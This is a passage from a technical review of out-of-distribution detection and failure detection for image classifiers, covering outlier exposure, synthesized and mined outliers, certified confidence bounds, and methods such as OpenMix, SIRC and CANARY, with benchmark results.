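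Outlier exposure did almost nothing here for Places365 and CIFAR-100. The Places365 classifier trained on outliers that mostly show objects, so it probably learned little about telling one kind of scene from another. Outlier exposure helped more on Tiny ImageNet, but there the auxiliary outliers and the closest test outliers both come from ImageNet. Even though their classes differ, the shared source makes the test easier than one with outliers from an unrelated source.

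Some artificial outliers were also hard to detect. On noise images in which every value is either −1 or 1, outlier exposure only reduced the Tiny ImageNet classifier's false alarm rate from 51.7% to 49.0%. The score was part of the problem, since replacing the MSP with the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution raised the AUROC on another kind of noise from 76.5% to 97.1%. The new score also reduced the average false alarm rate from 14.0% to 7.5% for Tiny ImageNet and from 28.2% to 19.6% for Places365. For CIFAR-10, the rate changed by only half a percentage point.

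Fine-tuning with outliers barely affected accuracy on familiar images, raising the error rate on CIFAR-10 from 5.16% to 5.27%. Training with outliers from the start lowered the error rate to 4.26% and the false alarm rate to 6.2%.

Outlier exposure also improved calibration. To measure this, Hendrycks and colleagues mixed equal numbers of familiar images and outliers and counted every answer on an outlier as wrong. Even after temperature scaling, the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence differed from its accuracy by 19.4 percentage points (root mean square). With outlier exposure, the difference was 9.3 points.

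### Other detectors, and generated outliers

Outlier exposure also works for models that don't classify. A density model such as PixelCNN++ gives each image a negative log-likelihood, which is higher for less probable images. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned PixelCNN++ on pairs of images, one from CIFAR-10 and one auxiliary outlier, and added a penalty when the outlier's value wasn't at least one unit per pixel higher than the CIFAR-10 image's. For example, if the CIFAR-10 image has 3.0 units per pixel and the outlier has 3.4, the gap is 0.4, which is 0.6 too small, so the penalty is 0.6 per pixel.

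Outlier exposure raised the average AUROC from 65.8% to 83.7%. On house numbers, AUROC rose from 15.8%, far worse than chance, to 75.8%. But a detector set to catch 95% of the house numbers would still wrongly flag 86.9% of the CIFAR-10 photographs.

Language models gave similarly mixed results. A model that predicts newspaper text word by word had a false alarm rate of 48.5% when detecting 90% of texts from emails, weblogs and other web sources. Outlier exposure with Wikipedia text reduced this to 1.0%. For a model that predicts one character at a time, the rate fell only from 99.0% to 89.4%.

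Hendrycks and colleagues also compared real outliers with generated ones. Kimin Lee and colleagues had proposed training a classifier together with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a network that learns to produce artificial images. The GAN produces images near the boundaries between the classes, and the classifier learns to give them low-confidence predictions. Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers this way and then fine-tuned them with real outliers.

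| Familiar images | False alarms, MSP alone | With GAN images | With GAN images, then real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 37.3% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.6% | 66.2% | 49.0% |

The GAN images improved the AUROC slightly, from 88.1% to 89.6% on CIFAR-10, but didn't help at the strict threshold. Lee and colleagues had tuned a separate network for each kind of test outlier, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues used one network with default settings for all of them. That put the GAN method at a disadvantage compared with its original tests, though an operator who doesn't know which outliers to expect couldn't tune for them either. The result also depends on the image generators of the time, which could not reliably produce images as large as those in Tiny ImageNet.

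### What makes auxiliary outliers useful

The variety of the outliers seems to matter most. Hendrycks and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with outliers from 10, 30 and 50 of the CIFAR-100 classes, and the average AUPR was 78.5%, 85.1% and 85.3%, respectively. Almost all of the improvement came between 10 and 30 classes. Even ten classes were much better than none, since the AUPR in the main experiments was 59.2% without outliers. With Tiny Images as the outliers, it was 90.5%.

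More classes also meant more images in this experiment, since each CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images. But two other results suggest that the number of images matters less. A CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved with CIFAR-10 as its outliers, although CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in its ten classes. When Hendrycks and colleagues used only 50,000 of the Tiny Images, detection was almost as good as before. In 2026, Wan and colleagues randomly discarded part of their auxiliary outliers and similarly found that using more of them did not always give the best results.

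The auxiliary outliers don't have to resemble the test outliers. Exposure to ordinary photographs cut an SVHN classifier's false alarms from 6.4% to 0.1% when the test outliers were photographed letters. The exact source of the auxiliary outliers doesn't always matter either. Replacing Wikipedia sentences with text from Project Gutenberg, a library of old books, changed the film review classifier's AUROC from 89.3% to 90.1%.

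It is less clear how closely auxiliary outliers should resemble the familiar data. If they are too different, the network can separate the two groups with a trivial cue, as happened with noise and unprocessed text. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave the most difficult outliers more weight in training, detection improved on the hardest test outliers but got slightly worse on noise. A varied collection probably needs both difficult and easier outliers.

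Such a collection may not exist. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of translating from a less widely spoken language, for which there may be little other text. Another example is detecting defects in industrial machines from sound. Recordings of healthy machines are plentiful, but defects are rare, so it is hard to record many different kinds.

### After Tiny Images

For several years most researchers used 80 Million Tiny Images as auxiliary outliers for CIFAR classifiers. Its creators withdrew it after Birhane and Prabhu pointed out that it contained offensive images. Bitterwolf and colleagues used OpenImages, another large collection of varied photographs, for their main experiments. The OpenOOD benchmark uses small ImageNet photographs from 597 classes that do not overlap with its familiar or test classes. Wan and colleagues still used 300,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images in an additional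 test.

The change in the source of auxiliary outliers makes results hard to compare. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are labelled subsets of Tiny Images, so in 2018 the familiar images, the auxiliary outliers and the closest test outliers all came from that dataset. In the OpenOOD benchmark, the auxiliary outliers share their origin with Tiny ImageNet, one of the test collections.

This can have a large effect. Wan and colleagues trained a CIFAR-100 classifier with the benchmark's auxiliary outliers and set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. The classifier then accepted 0.2% of the Tiny ImageNet outliers and 61.3% of the CIFAR-10 outliers. The benchmark's figure for near OOD data is the average of the two, 30.7%, compared with 54.8% for the MSP of an ordinary classifier. Nearly all the remaining errors are on CIFAR-10, the only near OOD dataset whose images come from a different source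 than the auxiliary outliers.

Keeping the classes separate is therefore not enough if the images share other traits. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses a stricter rule for data such as sensor recordings. It divides the outlier datasets into two groups, and when it tests on one group, it takes auxiliary outliers only from the other.

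### Near and far outliers under the same training

Bitterwolf and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier with several methods that use auxiliary outliers, in this case OpenImages photographs. All used the same network and nearly the same training. The table gives the share of outliers accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. These are miss rates, so they are not comparable with the false-alarm rates from 2018.

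| Test outliers | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, with OE | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, with OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth noise | 65.8% | 0.0% | 71.0% | 0.1% |
| Classrooms | 50.0% | 0.0% | 78.3% | 0.0% |
| Faces | 76.0% | 0.5% | – | – |
| House numbers | 47.9% | 9.6% | 75.5% | 47.4% |
| Tiny Images | 53.4% | 42.3% | 77.4% | 77.4% |
| The other CIFAR collection | 60.4% | 54.1% | 80.6% | 84.6% |

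Outlier exposure worked very well on far outliers. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the average over seven test collections fell from 53.0% to 15.2%. Detection of near outliers improved a little for the CIFAR-10 classifier and got slightly worse for the CIFAR-100 classifier. Accuracy on familiar images barely changed, going from 95.2% to 95.1% for CIFAR-10 and staying at 77.2% for CIFAR-100.

Tiny Images and OpenImages both contain all sorts of photographs. Yet the row for Tiny Images shows that the CIFAR-100 classifier accepted 77.4% of them, compared with only 1.3% of OpenImages photographs that it had not seen in training. It had evidently not learned a general notion of "an object outside these hundred classes". It may have learned to recognize how OpenImages photographs look after resizing, or what they typically show. Neither cue would help it reject Tiny Images, because CIFAR images come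 from that dataset.

Scores that measure only whether an input resembles the auxiliary outliers performed worst on near outliers. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, the table below compares two such scores with outlier exposure and with the product that Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend for unknown situations.

| Score | House numbers accepted | CIFAR-10 images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure, MSP | 47.4% | 84.6% |
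| Extra class, its probability alone | 11.6% | 93.9% |
| Discriminator alone | 10.8% | 95.3% |
| Discriminator times top class probability | 37.3% | 82.7% |

An uninformative detector would accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, so the discriminator was useless on them, as the theory predicts for outliers unlike those in training. Multiplying its score by the top class probability helped on CIFAR-10 but also caused more house numbers to be accepted, since the classifier is confident about some of them.

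Sharing features with a discriminator unexpectedly helped an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier detect outliers. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained the two as one network, the average share of outliers that the classifier's MSP accepted fell from 53.0% to 29.3%, even though nothing in the training loss pushed the classifier's own probabilities toward uniform on outliers. On CIFAR-100, the share hardly changed.

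### Choosing and making better outliers

Many later methods try to select outliers that are more useful for training than random ones. Some mine a large collection for hard examples. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives four auxiliary outliers MSPs of 94%, 60%, 45% and 34%. Training on the last would hardly change the network, because its MSP is already close to the target of one third. A mining method keeps the first two and repeats the selection as the network changes. POEM refines this approach by searching for outliers near the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar data.

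MixOE blends familiar images with outliers. If 60% of each pixel's value comes from a dog photograph and 40% from an outlier, the target for the blended image is 60% of the label "dog" plus 40% of the uniform distribution. With three classes, this gives "dog" a probability of 73.3% and each of the other two 13.3%. Training on such targets should make the classifier lose confidence gradually as an image becomes less like the familiar data.

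DivOE instead alters the outliers. It changes their pixels slightly to increase the outlier loss, which makes the classifier more confident, and then trains the classifier to be unsure about the altered images. The pixel step resembles the one in ODIN but happens during training. DOE and DAL also train on harder versions of the available outliers. DAL looks for the worst case within a limited distance of the outlier distribution.

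VOS and NPOS synthesize outliers as feature vectors, so they don't need a collection of real outliers. VOS assumes that the features of each class follow a bell-shaped distribution and draws points from its edge. For example, if a single feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the least likely of 10,000 random draws typically lies about 3.9 from the mean. The network learns to treat such points as outliers. DREAM-OOD uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to turn points like these into realistic pictures.

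Two recent comparisons include many of these methods. Wan and colleagues followed the OpenOOD benchmark and trained a ResNet-18. Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, fine-tuned a wide residual network with Tiny ImageNet as the auxiliary outliers and tested it on textures and scenes, all far from CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of outliers that CIFAR-10 classifiers accept when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images. AOE and RecOE are the two groups' own methods.

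| Method | Wan and colleagues, near | Wan and colleagues, far | Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, no outliers | 48.2% | 31.7% | 52.2% |
| Outlier exposure | 19.8% | 13.1% | 13.8% |
| POEM (mined outliers) | – | – | 17.8% |
| MixOE (blended images) | 51.5% | 33.8% | 13.6% |
| DivOE (altered outliers) | – | – | 11.7% |
| DOE (harder outliers) | 20.4% | 15.6% | – |
| DAL (worst-case outliers) | 20.9% | 21.4% | – |
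| VOS (synthesized features) | 57.0% | 40.4% | – |
| NPOS (synthesized features) | 32.6% | 20.6% | – |
| AOE (softened targets) | 17.4% | 10.6% | – |
| RecOE (separate subspaces) | – | – | 4.4% |

Plain outlier exposure holds up surprisingly well. MixOE was about as good in one comparison but worse than training without outliers in the other, so its performance depends on the set-up. POEM builds on the energy score, so its fairest comparison is with ordinary energy training, which accepted practically the same share of outliers (18.2%). DOE and DAL had no advantage on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 they accepted 45.4% and 47.3% of far outliers, compared with 54.8% for outlier exposure. Neither research group tested every method as its inventors intended, and each was probably most careful with its own method.

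As in the GAN result of 2018, real outliers worked better than synthesized features on CIFAR-10. But NPOS improved considerably on an ordinary classifier without any real outliers, which makes it an option for the machine defects and rare languages in *AP-OOD*.

### Softer targets and separate subspaces

AOE's softened targets helped most on far outliers with CIFAR-100, where the share of outliers accepted fell from 54.8% to 46.1%. But Wan and colleagues also tried random soft targets, which contain no information about what an outlier resembles, and these lowered the share to 50.2%. So about half of the gain may not come from information about resemblance. The measurements are also noisy, with standard deviations of two to four points.

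Wan and colleagues got a much larger improvement from a better network than from AOE's better target. When they switched from a ResNet-18 to a wide residual network, plain outlier exposure accepted only 36.3% of far outliers and AOE accepted 35.0%.

RecOE works on the features rather than the outputs. It learns two subspaces (sets of directions in the feature space), one meant to reconstruct the features of familiar images and the other those of auxiliary outliers. The detection score is the reconstruction error in the outlier subspace minus the error in the familiar subspace.

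Suppose there are only two features, and familiar images vary mainly along the first while outliers vary mainly along the second. Reconstructing an image with features (0.8, 0.6) from the first feature alone loses the 0.6, a squared error of 0.36. Reconstructing it from the second alone loses the 0.8, a squared error of 0.64. The score is the second error minus the first, or 0.28, and because it is positive, the image looks familiar. An image with features (0.6, 0.8) would score −0.28 and look like an outlier. The actual method also centers the features on each group's average. During training, the network changes its features to keep the two groups apart.

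In the CIFAR-10 experiment, RecOE cut the share of outliers accepted from 13.8% to 4.4%. Most of the improvement came from forcing the subspaces apart, since without that part of the loss it accepted 29.2% of outliers. Its accuracy was 94.7%, compared with 94.8% for the ordinary classifier, and each pass over the training data took 18% longer than with outlier exposure.

These tests contained no near outliers. In a harder test, Shen and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes as familiar data and 800 others as auxiliary outliers. At the strict threshold, RecOE did better, accepting 63.6% of the test outliers compared with 69.2% for outlier exposure. But its AUROC, which measures performance across all thresholds, was lower, at 80.8% compared with 85.8%.

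### What outlier exposure costs

The 2018 experiments measured accuracy on familiar images only. The loss of more than ten percentage points that Li and colleagues found was on images with a covariate shift. They trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and another with the OpenOOD auxiliary outliers, and repeated both with three random seeds. The shifted images came from three collections:

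- STL-10, photographs of mostly the same classes, from which they removed the one class that CIFAR-10 lacks
- CINIC-10, a larger collection with the same ten classes
- CIFAR-10-C, which contains CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, fog and compression

Li and colleagues attribute the loss to training the model to be uncertain on such a wide range of inputs. For an operator whose cameras get dirty or whose patients come from a new hospital, the loss could outweigh the benefit of catching more outliers.

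The choice of outliers may have made the loss worse. The photographs in STL-10 and many of those in CINIC-10 come from ImageNet, as do the auxiliary outliers, so the network may have learned to treat any ImageNet photograph as an outlier. That would not explain a loss on CIFAR-10-C, whose images come from CIFAR-10. A test with auxiliary outliers from several unrelated sources would help distinguish the two explanations.

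Li and colleagues also report a marked loss of accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but three other groups found much smaller losses. Wan and colleagues used the same kind of network and the same auxiliary outliers, and accuracy fell by only 0.4 points on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about 0.1 points both when Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned and when Bitterwolf and colleagues trained from the start. Outlier exposure thus appears to reduce accuracy on familiar images only slightly in most set-ups. However, none of these three groups tested shifted images, so their findings do not contradict the more worrying result on such images.

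Li and colleagues also tested the extra class for outliers. They trained a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-100 classes, "keyboard" and "porcupine", with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class, and tested it on the rest of CIFAR-100. The network recognized bottles and cans as outliers because they resemble cups, but it often failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Li and colleagues conclude that an extra class only works if the training outliers are very similar to those encountered in use.

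However, two classes of outliers are very few, and the 2018 experiments had already shown how much variety matters. Bitterwolf and colleagues used varied photographs from OpenImages as the extra class and obtained good results on outliers that looked quite different. With the largest ordinary-class probability as the score, their CIFAR-10 classifier accepted 7.5% of house numbers and 2.1% of smooth noise images, compared with 47.9% and 65.8% for an ordinary classifier. An extra class can therefore generalize to far outliers. The criticism still holds for near outliers, such as the hamsters and mice. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the same method accepted 84.5% of CIFAR-10 images.

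### Guarantees against worst-case outliers

All of these experiments test a detector on a sample of outliers. An attacker could take an outlier that the detector catches and imperceptibly alter its pixels until the classifier assigns it high confidence. Methods such as DivOE train on altered outliers, but they only cover the alterations that their search finds. Certified training aims to bound the confidence for every alteration up to a fixed size.

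One common technique is to calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose two pixels have the values 0.5 and 0.2, and an attacker may change each by up to 0.1. A neuron that computes twice the first minus the second normally outputs 0.8. With the permitted changes, its output can range from 0.5 to 1.1. Repeating this calculation layer by layer gives a range for the difference between any two logits. If no logit of a three-class classifier can exceed another by more than 0.5, the MSP can't exceed about 45%. In the outlier loss, certified training replaces the actual confidence with this upper limit, so the network learns to keep the limit low.

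The guarantee applies to one outlier at a time and only to small changes in its pixels. For a new outlier, someone can repeat the calculation, but the resulting limit on confidence may be too high to be useful. The method does not ensure low confidence on every kind of unfamiliar input.

The calculated ranges are also wider than the true ones. If two neurons both copy the first pixel and the network subtracts one from the other, the result is always zero, but a calculation that treats the neurons separately gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. These errors build up over many layers. Networks with tight limits therefore tend to be smaller or less flexible, which makes training harder and can reduce accuracy.

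A compromise is to certify only a small discriminator and combine it with an ordinary classifier. Let $q$ be the discriminator's probability that the input is familiar, $p_k$ the classifier's probability for class $k$, and $K$ the number of classes. If the combined probability of class $k$ is $q\,p_k + (1-q)/K$, as in the ideal solution of outlier exposure, a limit on $q$ also limits the confidence. With ten classes and $q$ certified to be at most 0.2, the combined confidence is at most 28%, whatever the classifier outputs. The combined model predicts the same class as the classifier alone, so accuracy does not suffer.

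The small discriminator usually gives useful limits on confidence only for outliers far from familiar images. If an outlier is close enough that a permitted change can turn it into a familiar image, no detector can guarantee low confidence on every permitted version of the outlier and still accept the familiar image.

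## Experiments on catching wrong answers

Outlier exposure makes a classifier less confident about unfamiliar images, but *OpenMix* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) found that it made wrong answers about familiar images harder to detect. The experiments used three kinds of network and 300,000 random photographs as auxiliary outliers. In the table, the threshold accepts 95% of right answers.

| Classifier | AUROC, MSP alone | AUROC, with OE | Wrong answers accepted, MSP alone | Wrong answers accepted, with OE |
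|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 90.1% | 90.0% | 43.3% | 46.9% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 93.1% | 93.1% | 30.2% | 38.8% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 93.1% | 91.4% | 38.6% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 84.9% | 83.8% | 65.7% | 71.1% |
| CIFAR-100, wide ResNet | 88.5% | 86.4% | 56.6% | 63.0% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 86.2% | 84.3% | 62.8% | 70.4% |

For two of the CIFAR-10 networks, the AUROC hardly changed, and performance was worse only at the strict threshold. On CIFAR-100, both measures got worse for every network.

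An ideal network trained with outlier exposure would not show this on inputs that are certainly familiar, because their MSP would still equal the true probability of the top class. But it would be less confident on familiar images that resemble the auxiliary outliers, including ones it labels correctly. Zhu and colleagues found that outlier exposure considerably lowered confidence in correct answers.

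The researchers' own explanation concerns the network's features. They divide the average distance between the features of images in the same class by the average distance between class centers. If these distances are 2 and 4, the ratio is 0.5, and if training changes them to 1 and 5, it falls to 0.2. Outlier exposure lowered this ratio. Compact, widely separated classes leave room between them for outliers. But a cat that the network mistakes for a dog already lies close to the dogs, and moving the dogs closer together makes the cat harder to tell apart from them. The measurements fit this explanation but don't establish the cause, because the training also changes other things about the network.

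### Mixing outliers with training images

As a remedy, Zhu and colleagues propose OpenMix, which adds a "none of these" class and trains on blended images like those in MixOE. It assigns the outlier's share of the target to this extra class instead of spreading it over the known classes. After training, the confidence score is still the MSP, computed over the known classes only.

OpenMix needs both the extra class and the blending. On CIFAR-10, the wide ResNet accepted 30.2% of its wrong answers after ordinary training and 30.1% with the extra class alone. Blending with uniform targets, as in MixOE, raised the share to 49.7%. OpenMix lowered it to 22.1%.

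OpenMix also raised this network's accuracy from 95.9% to 97.2% and cut its AURC from 0.48% to 0.23%. Some of the drop in AURC comes from making fewer mistakes rather than from ranking them better. Error detection improved much less on CIFAR-100, where the share of wrong answers accepted fell from 56.6% to 55.0%, a change about as large as the variation between training runs. AURC there was 4.68% with ordinary training and 3.96% with OpenMix. RegMixup, which blends familiar images with each other and uses no outliers, came close at 4.04%.

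The next table compares the two detection tasks for the wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. The outlier figures are averages over six datasets, all very different from CIFAR-10.

| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Outliers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 30.2% | 40.8% |
| Max logit | 37.0% | 26.7% |
| Energy score | 39.1% | 25.5% |
| ODIN | 62.0% | 26.9% |
| Outlier exposure | 38.8% | 3.5% |
| OpenMix | 22.1% | 16.9% |

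The methods in the first four rows use the same trained network, so differences in accuracy don't affect their comparison. Of these methods, the MSP is best at catching errors and worst at catching outliers. OpenMix beats the MSP at both tasks, but it accepts almost five times as many outliers as outlier exposure does.

### A benchmark for every source of failure

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, object to how researchers usually test OOD detectors. Most papers say the purpose is to catch a classifier's failures, but in their tests a detector scores higher for accepting familiar images that the classifier gets wrong. If the tests count covariate shifts as OOD, a detector also scores higher for flagging shifted images that the classifier gets right.

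The benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, FD-Shifts, asks only whether the answer is wrong. It uses CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers, wildlife camera photographs, tissue images and a regrouped part of ImageNet. Besides ordinary test images, it includes:

- damaged images, with 15 kinds of damage at five strengths
- unfamiliar kinds of a known class, such as a breed of ape that was absent from the training data
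- new classes, both near and far

One benchmark compared detectors from four research fields whose methods had rarely been tested against one another. Some of these detectors change the classifier's training and therefore its accuracy, so the benchmark ranks them by AURC, which reflects both the classifier's accuracy and how well the detector ranks errors. ConfidNet trains an additional network to estimate the probability of the right class. It ranked errors better than a softmax baseline with dropout, which averages the predictions of 50 runs with random parts of the network switched off. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and on CIFAR-100 the baseline had an AURC of 6.7%, compared with 7.3% for ConfidNet (lower is better).

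The table gives the AURC of three scores for vision transformers trained on CIFAR-100. Lower is better. Every answer to an outlier counts as wrong, which is why the values in the last two rows are so high.

| Test images | MSP | Max logit | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.4% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Damaged | 6.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| Unfamiliar kinds of a known class | 7.0% | 8.6% | 15.8% |
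| New classes, from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 22.6% | 21.9% |
| New classes, house numbers | 45.6% | 45.2% | 47.0% |

Across the benchmark, at least one of two softmax baselines, the plain MSP and the MSP with dropout, was the best or close to it on everything except new classes. Methods designed for OOD detection led consistently only on far outliers. However, an operator would not know in advance which of the two baselines to use, and the choice can matter a great deal. On tissue images with a shift, the vision transformer's AURC was 6.3% with the plain MSP and 30.4% with dropout.

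Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding often makes the MSP look worse than it is. Suppose the top logit exceeds the second-highest by 18 for one image and by 25 for another, with all other logits far lower. The second image has a slightly higher MSP, but 32-bit numbers round both to exactly 1, so the two can't be ranked. With a vision transformer, the MSP was rounded to 1 for 82% of the CIFAR-10 images. Switching to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC for errors from 85.9% to 94.9%. Comparisons that used 32-bit numbers may have understated the baseline's performance, especially for accurate and very confident networks.

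### Errors and outliers in one stream

FD-Shifts measures every source of failure in the same way, but its tests with new classes leave out the images from known classes that the classifier gets wrong. A classifier in use receives these images mixed with outliers, and its operator wants to reject both. Xia and Bouganis (2022) studied this problem in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*.

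A score can improve at OOD detection simply by ranking the classifier's mistakes on familiar images as safer to accept, which lets more wrong answers through. Yang and colleagues found this with the max logit.

A ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes misclassified 19% of test images from those classes. At the threshold that accepts 95% of right answers, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) accepted 52.1% of wrong answers and 43.3% of outliers, averaged over nine outlier collections. The energy score accepted 69.8% of wrong answers and 35.3% of outliers.

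Suppose this classifier receives 1,000 inputs, 900 familiar and 100 outliers. It gets 729 of the familiar ones right and 171 wrong. The measured rates give the following numbers of accepted inputs.

| Detector | Right answers | Wrong answers | Outliers | Coverage | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 171 | 100 | 100% | 27.1% |
| MSP | 693 | 89 | 43 | 82.5% | 16.0% |
| Energy score | 693 | 119 | 35 | 84.7% | 18.2% |

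The error rate counts accepted outliers as errors. With the MSP, the system declines 175 inputs, 36 of which it would have answered correctly. About one in six accepted answers is still wrong.

The energy score accepts 30 more misclassified inputs than the MSP but 8 fewer outliers, so it is the better choice if accepting an outlier does about four times as much harm as accepting a misclassified input. It is also better if outliers are common. With 500 outliers among the 1,000 inputs, the error rate after rejection would be 41% for the MSP and 39% for the energy score. The operator can decide how to weigh the two harms, but usually has little idea how many outliers will arrive.

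With a single score, such as the MSP after outlier exposure, the same threshold has to be used for both misclassified and out-of-distribution inputs. A second score allows the two to be treated differently.

### Combining two scores

Xia and Bouganis keep the MSP for catching errors and add a score that carries information about outliers. One of their choices is the residual, the part of an image's feature vector that lies outside the main directions in which familiar images vary. Let $s$ be the negative of its length, so that a low value is suspicious. Their method, SIRC, computes

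$$-(1-\text{MSP})\left(1+e^{-(s-a)/\sigma}\right), \qquad a = \mu - 3\sigma,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $s$ on familiar data. For an image with an average $s$, the second factor is 1.05, so the MSP alone practically decides. For an image five standard deviations below the mean, the factor is 8.4. If that image has an MSP of 95%, SIRC ranks it level with an average image whose MSP is 60%.

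On the same ResNet-50, SIRC accepted 52.1% of wrong answers, the same share as the MSP, but only 35.0% of outliers. In the example with 1,000 inputs, it would accept 89 wrong answers and 35 outliers, giving a coverage of 81.7% and an error rate of 15.2%.

SIRC is not the best possible combination, however. The optimal rule by Narasimhan and colleagues is a weighted sum of the probability of an error and the density ratio of outliers to familiar inputs. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, prove that a weighted sum is also best when the operator must accept a certain share of familiar inputs. SIRC instead multiplies two factors. If the MSP is exactly 1, the first factor is zero and the image gets the highest possible score however strange its features are, whereas a weighted sum could still reject it.

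But the density ratio is unknown, and Franc and colleagues prove that the limits on learning OOD detection from familiar inputs alone also apply to this combined task. One option is to estimate the ratio from unlabeled inputs recorded while the classifier is in use, some of which will be outliers. Another is to replace the ratio with an existing outlier score.

Narasimhan and colleagues tried both. The table shows some of their results for a CIFAR-100 classifier on a test set that was half outliers, with an accepted outlier penalized three times as much as an accepted error. The numbers are the average penalty per accepted input over all levels of rejection. SIRC and the weighted sum both use the residual.

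| Outliers | MSP | SIRC | Weighted sum | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.318 | 0.270 | 0.204 | 0.312 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 0.337 | 0.333 | 0.308 | 0.305 |
| Textures | 0.350 | 0.355 | 0.461 | 0.259 |

The weighted sum did best on house numbers and worst by far on textures, where the residual was evidently unreliable. SIRC falls back on the MSP in such cases, so a bad second score does little harm. SIRC's form may be theoretically inferior, but it is safer for someone who can't check the second score against real outliers.

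Outlier exposure had a lower cost than the MSP on all three collections, even though it is weak at catching wrong answers. When outliers are this common and missing them is penalized this heavily, catching more of them can make up for missing some wrong answers. The balance would be different for a system that rarely receives outliers.

### Two thresholds

A simpler option is to give each score its own threshold and accept an answer only if it passes both. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, tested this with the MSP as the error score and many outlier scores. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, adding the best outlier score reduced the AURC on a mix of familiar images and far outliers from 36.8% to 31.3%. With near outliers, it fell only from 20.3% to 19.6%.

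These figures are optimistic because they use the best pair of thresholds for the test data at every level of coverage. A second threshold can't make such a result worse, because the operator could set it low enough to let everything pass. In a more realistic test, Li, Sha and colleagues chose the thresholds using CIFAR-10 as the outliers and then tested on handwritten digits. They measured the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of familiar inputs that the system accepts and gets right. Adding the second score raised F1 from 24.4% to 26.0%. With the best thresholds for the digits, F1 would have risen from 27.2% to 31.9%.

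On near outliers, better training helped more than a second score. A training recipe based on stronger image augmentation and more stable optimization raised the F1 score of the plain MSP from 67.4% to 70.7%, while the best second score on the original network reached 67.7%. The recipe also raised accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%.

A threshold set on one dataset may not carry over to new data. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026), a study of eye photographs, set an MSP threshold on validation data to reach 95% accuracy. On test images from the original source, the system answered 88% of cases with 94.7% accuracy. On two outside collections, it answered only 67% and 59% of cases, yet its accuracy still fell well short of the target, at 85.0% and 66.5%.

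### Does the baseline still hold?

The MSP was still hard to beat for ordinary image classifiers in 2026. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) compared 20 detectors on five ImageNet classifiers. The test images belonged to known classes, but some were damaged, some were unusually difficult, and some were drawings or other renditions instead of photographs. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting wrong answers from three of the classifiers.

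| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.4% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| Max logit | 80.2% | 80.8% | 78.5% |
| Energy score | 77.4% | 76.0% | 67.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 42.3% | 80.7% | 77.6% |
| SIRC with the residual | 84.7% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| CANARY | 85.5% | 85.8% | 84.1% |

CANARY, Shin and Kim's own method, also uses the residual, but measures its distance from the residuals of training images that the classifier correctly assigned to the predicted class. It then combines this distance with the MSP, which gets 70% to 95% of the weight. Its gains over the MSP are less than one percentage point and are largest where the MSP is weakest, but it ranked errors at least as well as the MSP in 382 of 385 combinations of classifier and test. Like the MSP, it misses an image whose features are typical of the wrong class.

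In the ImageNet tests of *probly* (2026), a software library for estimating uncertainty, an ordinary single classifier was highly competitive with more elaborate methods. Evidential methods, which train a network to estimate how uncertain its own probabilities are, were consistently worse.

Unlike a standard classifier, a vision-language model such as CLIP has no fixed list of classes. It compares an image with a short text for each candidate class, and a softmax over the similarities gives the probabilities. The largest probability is the counterpart of the MSP. Lafon, Karmim and colleagues (2025) found in *ViLU* that existing methods struggled to beat this baseline at catching CLIP's errors. However, this baseline does less well when CLIP is often wrong or the classes are very similar. In one of their examples, CLIP confidently labels an American Eskimo dog "Siberian husky".

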